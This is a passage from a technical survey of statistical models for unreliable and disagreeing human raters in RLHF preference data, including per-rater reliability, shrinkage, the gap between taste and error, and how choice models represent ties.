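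$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label from rater $j$. The maximization step then recomputes each matrix as a set of weighted proportions:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}(y_{ij}=k)}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

Huang and colleagues use three labels, including a tie, but two labels are enough to show one cycle. Suppose raters A, B and C each label the same ten pairs. All three choose the left output in five pairs and the right output in one. In the other four, A and B choose right and C chooses left. We first assume that every rater is correct 70% of the time and that the left and right outputs are equally likely to be better.

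In the expectation step, the five pairs with three votes for left have odds of $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or 12.7 to 1, that left is better, which is a probability of 0.93. For the pair with three votes for right, the probability that left is better is 0.07. In the four split pairs, C's vote cancels one of the other two, so the probability that left is better is 0.30.

The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractions of a pair. Left is better in 5 × 0.93 + 4 × 0.30 + 0.07 = 5.9 pairs, and right is better in the remaining 4.1. C chose left in 5.8 of the 5.9 pairs where left was better, but chose right in only 0.93 of the 4.1 where right was better. The same calculation gives the matrices for A and B. The following table shows only the correct answers from the matrices.

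| Rater | Chooses left when left is better | Chooses right when right is better |
|---|---|---|
| All, at the start | 70% | 70% |
| A and B, after one cycle | 78% | 91% |
| C, after one cycle | 99% | 23% |

The next expectation step uses these new figures. C chooses left almost regardless of the answer, so C's vote for left now multiplies the odds on left by only 1.3, whereas a vote for right would multiply the odds on right by 18. In the four split pairs, the probability that A and B are correct rises from 70% to 91%. Each further cycle makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, although the process can settle on a local optimum.

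The cycle estimates raters as more reliable when they agree with the others. If A and B both preferred longer outputs and only C checked the facts, the calculation would be the same, and C would still be estimated as the unreliable rater. The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, and a shared bias violates that assumption.

The matrices also have no term for the size of the reward gap. A pair with probabilities of 50–50 counts as half a success and half a failure for every rater who chose a side, so a rater who gets many close pairs will look less reliable. Huang and colleagues' claim that their scores don't unfairly penalise raters who get many ambiguous pairs therefore seems too strong.

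### What the matrices add to chatbot training

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters judged 10,461 pairs of chatbot outputs, with several judgments per pair. They used the estimated answers as labels for DPO, dropped the pairs that the method classified as ties, and weighted the loss for each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable raters agreed. The weighting is fairly mild. At the formula's standard setting, a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gives a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gives 0.88.

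The baseline was DPO trained on an ordinary vote. The researchers scored the resulting chatbots on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that measure how often a model's answers beat those of a GPT-4 model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for answer length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 50.8% to 52.0% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard. Gains were sometimes larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. For example, the Qwen model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

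Most of the improvement for Llama came from the estimated answers. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 37.5% with the estimated answers alone. With the weights alone it was 35.8%, which is about the same as the baseline.

However, the method also labelled 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the ordinary vote, so it trained on fewer and probably clearer pairs. Huang and colleagues also ran DPO without the pairs on which raters said they were least confident. This scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.2% on Arena-Hard, where it achieved about half of the full method's gain. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dropping doubtful pairs rather than from knowing which raters to trust. Dropping the same number of pairs by vote margin would have been a fairer test.

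Huang and colleagues' second dataset, HelpSteer2, is weaker evidence because it does not identify the raters. They instead treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one rater. Labels in different positions had somewhat different patterns, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate for Llama with DPO rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. But if a position contains labels from many people, its estimated reliability doesn't describe any individual rater.

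A confusion matrix fitted to votes alone also ignores the content of the outputs. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) combines the votes with a ranking model that uses each item's features. The expectation step starts from the ranking model's prediction and adjusts it for each vote, using the rater's estimated probability of reversing the true answer. Six simulated raters reversed 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of answers about wine quality, and the method estimated these rates as 3%, 9%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 27%. It recovered the right answer for 97.9% of pairs, compared with 95.9% for majority vote. It had no advantage with only three simulated raters, and almost none (78.1% against 78.0%) when five computer classifiers replaced the raters and compared images of digits.

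### Careful raters and spammers

A simpler approach assumes that people either try or don't. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a model with a hidden variable that is 1 when a rater labels with full care and 0 when the rater answers at random. If the variable can change from one label to the next, this amounts to giving each rater a personal lapse rate:

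$$P_j(1 \succ 2) = c_j\,\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{1 - c_j}{2}$$

where $c_j$ is the share of labels that the rater gives with care.

If the variable never changes, a few golden questions, which have known answers, are enough to classify most raters. Suppose careful raters get 90% of these questions right and spammers get 50%. A score of 12 out of 20 is then 338 times as likely from a spammer as from a careful rater. If one rater in ten is a spammer, a rater with this score has a 97% probability of being one. But the model would also classify an honest rater who finds the task hard and gets 60% right as a spammer. A model with only two types cannot represent such a rater, whereas one with a β or a personal lapse rate can.

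Some spammers follow a pattern instead of answering at random. Crowd-BT, an older model that Shejole and colleagues use as a baseline, treats each rater's answers as a mix of honest and reversed ones. A rater who reverses 20% of answers can pick the better output at most 80% of the time, however large the gap in quality. By contrast, the error rate of a rater with a positive β falls towards zero as the gap grows. Crowd-BT got the best result on the reading-difficulty data, at 70.02%. Another baseline, FactorBT, models habits, such as choosing the item on the left, instead of reversed answers.

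Comparing a rater's error rates on obvious and close pairs shows which of these models fits. If the rates are the same, the rater has lapses or a habit rather than a low β.

### Predicting β from the rater or the question

When raters have few labels each, we can try to borrow information from similar people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make β a weighted sum of a rater's characteristics:

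$$\beta(x) = x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_{38} x_{38}$$

Each $x$ records a fact about the rater, such as being aged 55 to 64. The weight on $x_1$ is fixed at 1, which sets the unit of β.

Liu and colleagues fitted this model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Other things being equal, β was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group. It was 0.20 higher for raters who were somewhat familiar with language models and 0.08 lower for those who were unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English added only 0.01.

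The confidence interval for ages 55 to 64, 0.277 to 0.289, seems far too narrow because the calculation treats all 42,306 comparisons as independent. They come from about 1,500 people, and age varies only between people. It is also doubtful that the coefficients measure rationality. They show how closely a group's choices follow the shared reward, and the same choices determine that reward. A group with unusual tastes would get a low β even if its members answered carefully.

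Allowing β to vary also makes the rewards less certain, and Liu and colleagues derive confidence intervals that include this extra uncertainty. In simulations with known parameters, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true values between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time. With the PRISM model, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the data could not show which review was better.

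They then used the intervals to choose among up to 128 generated answers, picking the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. A separate reward model scored the results higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small margins. Both selection rules used the same fitted βs, so the experiment shows a benefit from caution but does not test whether varying β works better than a single value.

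Liu, Shi and Sun also point out that the same rater may be very reliable on some prompts and much less so on others, and they describe models in which β varies with the type of prompt. Gupta and Narayanan grouped pairs with similar features and estimated a separate error rate for each rater in each group. With the five digit classifiers, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.7%. However, this method estimates each error rate from fewer labels.

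### How much overlap do the estimates need?

If two raters label the same pairs and often disagree, their labels don't show which of them is wrong. Suppose each rater $j$ is correct with probability $a_j$ on every pair and raters make mistakes independently. The rate at which A and B agree then satisfies

$$2\,\text{agree}_{AB} - 1 = (2a_A - 1)(2a_B - 1)$$

If raters A and B agree on 82% of pairs, both could be right 90% of the time, or one could always be right and the other right 82% of the time. A third rater, C, makes it possible to tell which. If C agrees with A on 66% of pairs and with B on 66%, the equations for the three agreement rates have only one solution in which the raters do better than chance. In that solution, A and B are right 90% of the time and C is right 70%.

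Estimating a confusion matrix therefore requires several raters per pair, in a pattern that links them. Huang and colleagues say that very few public preference datasets have several labels for each pair.

A model with a β for each rater needs less direct overlap between raters, because it also learns a reward for each output. Two raters who never see the same pair can still be linked through outputs that both have judged. Shejole and colleagues show that their reward update has a unique solution if the comparisons connect all the outputs in a single network. If half the raters only compared recipes and the other half only compared computer programs, doubling every β in the second group and halving the programs' rewards would not change any prediction. A neural reward model might link the two groups through features that recipes and programs share, such as clear layout, but this link depends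 on how well the model generalises.

Connection alone doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. The guarantee in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* requires a number of labels proportional to the number of raters times the number of items. For the face data, this product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of labels. The model estimates only about 13,000 quantities, so the requirement may be much stricter than necessary. Still, the guarantee offers little assurance about datasets of realistic size.

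Developers can improve the overlap by choosing which rater labels which pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that choose the rater and the pair together. At a gap of 1, a label from a rater with β = 2 carries about seven times as much information about the gap as one from a rater with β = 0.5, so it makes sense to send more pairs to the better rater. But sending too many leaves the other raters with too few labels to show whether their low β estimates were correct.

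### Shrinking estimates towards the average

Raters with few labels often get extreme scores by luck. Someone who labels three pairs and disagrees with the majority each time may be unreliable, or may have been given three pairs whose responses were close in quality. Huang and colleagues found a tail of MultiPref raters with reliability scores below 0.4 and traced it mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs.

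Shrinkage deals with this by mixing each rater's own estimate with the group average:

$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta^{\text{group}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance in true reliability across raters, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate, which falls as the rater gives more labels. Suppose true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A rater who gets 5 out of 10 test questions right has a weight $\omega_j$ of 0.25 and a shrunken estimate of 69%. A rater who gets 100 out of 200 right has a weight of 0.87 and an estimate of 53%. Both scored 50%, but only the second has answered enough questions to give good evidence of guessing.

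*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding built from pairwise judgments, gets a similar effect from a Beta(10, 2) prior on each rater's reliability. At full strength, this prior is equivalent to about ten extra labels, nine of them correct. Shejole and colleagues instead shrink β towards zero. In the earlier example of a rater who agrees with the rewards on 8 out of 10 pairs, their default prior lowers β from 1.39 to 0.90. With 80 out of 100, it lowers β only to 1.31. Shrinking towards zero treats a newcomer as a likely spammer, which is safer when spammers are common but gives good labels too little weight when most raters are careful.

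*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of the 227 MultiPref raters while it trains a language model. A group of raters still had low scores even when the prior mean was 0.95 or 0.99, which the paper interprets as evidence that the method finds truly noisy raters. That is plausible, since a strong prior would have kept raters with few labels near its mean. But the scores measure agreement with the model's own developing preferences, so a consistent rater with different values would also score badly.

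### Noisy raters and different uses of a scale

Some datasets ask raters to score each output, and raters use the scale differently. Suppose one rater always gives three outputs 40, 50 and 60, and another always gives them 10, 50 and 90. Both are consistent and put the outputs in the same order. A third rater, who gives them 40, 50 and 60 one day and 60, 40 and 50 the next, is noisy and is the only one of the three who should have a low β.

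Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for the use of the scale. The method takes a reward model's score $r$ and predicts the number that rater $j$ would give:

$$s = \alpha_j r + b_j + \text{error}$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is large for raters who spread their scores widely, the offset $b_j$ is high for raters who score generously, and the error term captures the noise. PEBS estimates both the slope and the offset for each rater and shrinks them towards the group average, without retraining the reward model.

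Raj tested this by predicting scores left out of the fit, using real 0-to-100 scores from 1,394 PRISM raters.

| Correction to the reward model's scores | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate slope and offset for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate slope and offset for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

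Shrunken personal slopes and offsets reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the common slope and offset. The offsets alone reduced it by 7.5% and the slopes alone by 0.7%, so most of the gain came from correcting for how high each person scores. Shrinkage helped most for people with few ratings. The personal correction beat the common one from five ratings per rater with shrinkage, but needed 20 to break even without it. With about three ratings, even the shrunken version did worse than the common correction.

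Predictions got worse for 28% of raters. Some of these raters may really be unusual, and pulling their estimates towards the average removes a true difference along with the noise. Raj therefore recommends checking how the method affects minority raters. Demographic groups would be a poor substitute for individual estimates here. Of six characteristics, including age, education and English fluency, only gender was significantly related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. This is compatible with the age effects Liu and colleagues found in PRISM, because they estimated β from the order of the scores, which doesn't depend on how a rater uses the scale.

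For the same reason, PEBS cannot make a reward model pick the winner more often. Stretching or shifting all of a rater's scores leaves their order unchanged as long as the slope is positive, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with and without the personal corrections. The average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs fell by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. The slopes must have caused this drop, because subtracting two scores from the same rater cancels the offset. The slope multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, as β does, but PEBS estimates it from the spread of a rater's scores rather than from mistakes.

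Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel the PRISM pairs and trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from raters outside the training set rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model and 8.8 for a Llama model. But if the new labels record only the winner, the uncorrected rewards would have produced almost identical labels. The gain would then come almost entirely from replacing human choices with the reward model's, rather than from the personal corrections.

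## When raters disagree, is that noise?

Reliability models give a rater less influence when the rater's choices depart from the shared reward. This works well for careless raters, but some raters depart from it because they want something different. Suppose a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets one output of 356 words and another of 53. One rater prefers the short output but clicks the long one by mistake. Another has no settled view and would choose the long output today and the short one tomorrow. Two more raters always disagree because one likes detail and the other doesn't.

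Mistakes, unstable judgments and real differences in taste look the same when each person gives only one label. A model that assigns everyone the same rewards has to treat all three as error.

### Taste or error?

The necklace outputs come from MultiPref. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2. They selected pairs on which raters chose different outputs, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often several for one pair.

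| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. This is plausible, but their categories describe how the outputs differ, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length decided the choice or show that the raters would choose the same way again. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further than the evidence when they take the result to mean that pure error explains less than a quarter of the disagreements. They argue that dataset builders should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake and publish each rater's labels, though they acknowledge that legitimate disagreement is hard to separate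 from error in practice.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, are noise. But Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that some HH-RLHF raters had to choose the more helpful output and others the less harmful one. A label that looks wrong in the combined data may be right under the rater's instructions.

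### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose 30% of raters have a reward gap of +3 in favour of output A, and the other 70% have a gap of −1. The average gap is

$$0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times (-1) = +0.2$$

so A is better on average. The minority choose A 95% of the time and the majority 27% of the time, which gives a pooled choice probability of

$$0.3\,\sigma(3) + 0.7\,\sigma(-1) = 0.474$$

A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives a gap of about −0.10 and ranks A second. The ranking reverses because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so the minority's strong preference adds less to the vote than to the average.

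Estimating each rater's reliability doesn't solve this. Suppose the same two groups split this way on many pairs, and the model gives every rater a β of at least 0. It can treat the majority as reliable, fitting a gap of −1 and giving the minority a β of 0, or do the reverse, fitting a gap of +3 and giving the majority a β of 0. The second solution fits the labels better, with an average loss of 0.54 against 0.62, because the minority's choices are more predictable. But an algorithm that alternates between fitting rewards and fitting βs, starting with equal βs, would begin near the pooled gap and settle on the first solution. Either way, the model treats one group's preferences as random clicking.

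The average of +0.2 also assumes that both groups have the same β. Choices can identify only β times the gap, so the minority might instead have a gap of +1 and a β of 3. The average gap would then be −0.4, and the pooled model would have the order right. To say that the minority care more, a developer needs evidence that the two groups are equally noisy, or a separate measure of preference strength.

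Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins, which amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, and that this ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. Fitting a model to numerical utilities by least squares would instead recover the average. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the aid.

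Sometimes no set of rewards fits the pooled choices. Imagine three equally large groups who rank three outputs A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Every rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same vote shares as an example. The log-odds around the loop add up to 2.08, but a single scale requires them to add up to zero. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same reward.

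A more powerful reward model wouldn't help here. Dong and colleagues show that a model distinguishing more outputs loses less information but has to reconcile more of these cycles. In their experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

If the same person judges the same thing twice, the answers can show whether the rater is unstable or just has unusual tastes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such repeats in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot outputs from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on the same scale. The paper paired near-identical items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least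 15 points. This was true of 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical outputs, so some of the inconsistencies in the other 71 may have been justified. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs involved prompts that the researchers considered unequally harmful.

The narrower tests are more convincing. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rewording of it. In PRISM, one rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

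Ghafouri and colleagues manually classified 44 PRISM cases in which ratings were inconsistent even though the prompts and outputs were identical. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had made up a judgment on the spot in 14. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

All of this concerns scores, so it may not fully apply to comparisons. A rater who scores more generously on some days could still pick the same winner every time.

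The researchers also asked what predicts inconsistency. For each rater, they divided the variance of harm scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ethnicity, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures predicted almost none of the variation in this ratio. The harm theme accounted for much more of the variation than the rater did (a variance of 0.036 compared with 0.008).

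If the same is true of comparisons, developers can't screen out unstable raters by their background. A single weight for each rater would also be crude, since stability seems to depend more on the topic than on the person.

Removing the less consistent half of raters also makes the combined judgment stricter, because the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

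Defenders of reliability weights have several good replies. Developers can estimate the weights from the labels rather than from demographics. A confusion matrix has a separate error rate for each direction, so it can represent the one-directional errors that Ghafouri and colleagues argue are poorly suited to standard noise models. Their ratio is also an imperfect measure of instability, because it can be high for a careful rater who distinguishes mild from severe cases within a theme. A rater who scores everything in a theme near 100 must have low variance, which may partly explain why consistent raters looked stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues also call it an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

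A strong argument against relying on a richer noise model is that different causes of disagreement need different remedies. A developer might discard a random answer, reword a question that people read in different ways, and keep a sincere minority view. A reliability model fitted to only one label from each rater on each pair provides little basis for distinguishing these cases.

A sensible compromise would be to weight raters by how well they agree with themselves instead of with other people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per rater. They estimate that 5% repetition would add \$250 to a \$5,000 labelling job. Such weights wouldn't penalise raters for having unusual tastes, but they would miss a rater who consistently misunderstands the instructions. A rater who always clicks on the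 left would also look perfectly reliable unless the repeats swapped the positions of the outputs.

### Shared indifference and split opinion

Repeats also help when the votes split 50–50. Every rater might find the outputs equally good, with a gap of 0, or half the raters might have a gap of +3 and the other half −3. The Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of zero in both cases. But if each rater judged the pair twice, indifferent raters would repeat their choice 50% of the time, and raters with a gap of +3 or −3 would do so 91% of the time.

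If everybody is indifferent, the chatbot can give either output, but if opinion is split, either one leaves half the users with something much worse than the alternative. It would then be better to ask users what they want or to adapt to each of them.

Reward models often score two outputs far apart even when raters are split over which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two outputs was 1.57 when raters agreed on the winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one output and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties.

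They also tested whether small gaps could identify the split pairs. They measured how often a model ranks a random split pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement pair, where guessing would score 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicts both a mean and a spread for each output's reward scored 0.62 and 0.58, which is better than chance but too low for flagging individual pairs.

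Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain one difficulty with learning the spread. If the rewards of outputs 1 and 2 have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the choice probability is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the probability unchanged, just as halving β cancels a doubling of the rewards.

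Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for each output, which record whether it clears a low bar $b_1$ and a high bar $b_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values at which $\Phi$ equals the two shares of yes answers, then

$$s = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = b_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the bars are at −1 and +1. If 84% of people put an output above the low bar and 16% put it above the high bar, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares for another output are 63% and 37%, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 3, so people disagree more about it.

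Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets, but they took the extra labels from other reward models and language-model judges. Each label came from comparing a single score with a cutoff, so it doesn't directly measure how much people disagree. A wide spread could mean either that people have different fixed tastes or that they keep changing their minds.

### A temperature for each value group

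*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups judgments by the values behind them and gives each group its own temperature, the inverse of β, so a higher temperature means noisier choices. A rater who appeals to safety in one comparison and to honesty in another has judgments in both groups. If a judgment belongs to several groups, the model averages their temperatures.

A temperature can represent one group being less predictable than another, but no positive temperature can turn a reward gap of +3 into −1. Parappan and Henao therefore let the rewards depend on the group as well. This brings back the problem of scale, because a flexible network could stretch a group's rewards to cancel out its temperature.

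On HH-RLHF, the model picked the preferred output 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a model without value groups. Its probabilities improved more clearly. Parappan and Henao fitted a line to observed against predicted choice frequencies in each group, where a slope of 1 is ideal. The average slope was 1.00 with value groups and 1.13 without them, and the standard deviation across groups fell from 0.15 to 0.06. The rewards also varied by group, so the improvement can't be attributed to the temperatures alone. A chatbot developer would also need a way to tell which values apply to a new user.

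### What are the raters there to do?

Whether a dissenting label is an error also depends on why the developer asked for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designer, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority to decide. The evidence may be about a fact or about public opinion, and the two call for different treatment.

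| Role | What disagreement means | What to do about a 30–70 split |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the designer | Some raters have misjudged what the designer wants | Check with the designer |
| Evidence about a fact | Some raters are wrong | Give reliable raters more weight |
| Evidence about public opinion | The public is divided | Record the shares |
| Authority to decide | People want different things | Use a fair decision rule |

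OpenAI treated raters mainly as stand-ins for its researchers when it trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly for agreeing with them at least 75% of the time. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classifies this approach as treating raters as evidence.

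Reliability weights make sense for stand-ins and for evidence about facts, because both have a standard by which raters can be wrong. If the aim is to measure public opinion, weighting people by how much they agree with others would distort the result.

The conditions for authority are stricter. Coyne argues that raters can have it only as a representative group whose decisions the developer accepts. Ordinary crowdworkers rarely meet these conditions. Even with a representative group, someone has to choose the decision rule. In the earlier example, output A loses under majority rule but wins on the average gap because the minority care more. More data about the raters wouldn't settle which rule is fairer.

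Coyne recommends a separate labelling process for each kind of question. Raters could provide evidence about a medicine's dose or about what the community finds offensive. They could follow the designer's wishes on tone, and have authority over how a chatbot handles political controversy. Asking only which output is better mixes these questions, so a rater's choice may reflect a mistake about the dose, a sincere preference about the tone, or both.

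## How can a choice model represent a tie?

Some interfaces let a rater who sees no difference between two outputs mark them as tied. The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, because its two choice probabilities, σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), already add up to 1. A developer who collects ties must either convert them into labels the model accepts or use a model with a third outcome.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

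The simplest option is to discard tied pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the example of Llama 3, whose developers kept only pairs with a clearly better response for DPO. This assumes that the remaining votes are enough to show the gap between two outputs. Suppose output 1 beats output 2 by 15 votes to 4. The fitted gap is log(15/4), or 1.3, whether raters also called no ties or a hundred. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, objects to this for chess. A score of 15 to 4 suggests a real difference in strength, but much less so if the players also drew many games for each decisive one.

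A model can also count each tie as half a win for each output. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's ranking did this. With a hundred ties, the score of 15 to 4 becomes 65 to 54, and the fitted gap falls to 0.19.

Some developers instead train the reward model towards a target probability of 0.5 on tied pairs, which is a soft label. The loss is then

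$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is half the loss for a win by output 1 plus half the loss for a win by output 2, so the two treatments are identical. It is lowest at a gap of 0.

Both assume that a tie carries the same information as a coin flip. Ten ties produce the same loss as five votes for each output, although ten ties suggest indifference and a 5–5 split may reflect opposite tastes. The fitted model also gives ties a probability of zero, so it can't predict how often raters will choose a tie.

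### A threshold on the perceived gap

In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed that a rater calls a tie when the gap between two outputs is too small to perceive. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the rater perceives the true gap plus a random error that follows a logistic distribution. The rater picks output 1 if the perceived gap is above a threshold α, picks output 2 if it is below −α, and otherwise calls a tie.

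Output 1 therefore wins when the error is above α − Δ, which has probability σ(Δ − α). The same argument for output 2 gives σ(−Δ − α), and ties take up the rest:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(2 \succ 1) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\Delta+\alpha) - \sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and two equal outputs, each output wins 37.8% of the time and the rater calls a tie 24.5% of the time. A threshold of 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Agresti (1992) points out in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* that the threshold model is the ordered-logit model with three possible answers. Adding more thresholds allows answers such as "slightly better".

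### A weight for the tie

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a rule about choices instead of a theory of perception. Give each output a strength $\lambda = e^r$. Luce's choice axiom, a principle from mathematical psychology, requires the odds of a win for output 1 against a win for output 2 to be $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, even when the rater has other answers to choose from. Davidson kept this rule and added that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

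$$P(\text{tie}) = \nu\sqrt{P(1 \succ 2)\,P(2 \succ 1)}$$

where ν is the tie weight. By the first rule, the win probabilities are $k\lambda_1$ and $k\lambda_2$ for some number $k$. The second rule then makes the tie probability $k\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$. Choosing $k$ so that the three add up to 1, and dividing everything by $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$, gives

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}$$

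Two equal outputs tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$. A tie weight of 0.649 makes this 24.5%, the same as a Rao–Kupper threshold of 0.5. (In general, the two models agree at a gap of 0 when $\nu = e^\alpha - 1$.)

### Why the models disagree about unequal outputs

The following table uses these two settings. The odds are the chance that the better output wins divided by the chance that the worse one wins.

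| Gap | Tie, Rao–Kupper | Tie, Davidson | Odds, Rao–Kupper | Odds, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.223 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.174 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.079 | 88 | 55 |

As the reward gap grows, ties become unlikely faster under Rao–Kupper than under Davidson's model, because the error has to cancel almost the whole gap to bring the perceived gap below the threshold. In the tail of the logistic distribution, each extra unit of gap makes this about 2.7 times less likely. Davidson's model treats a tie as a third output whose reward is midway between the other two, adjusted by the tie weight. Each extra unit of gap puts the tie only half a unit further behind the better output, so for large gaps it makes a tie about 1.65 times less likely.

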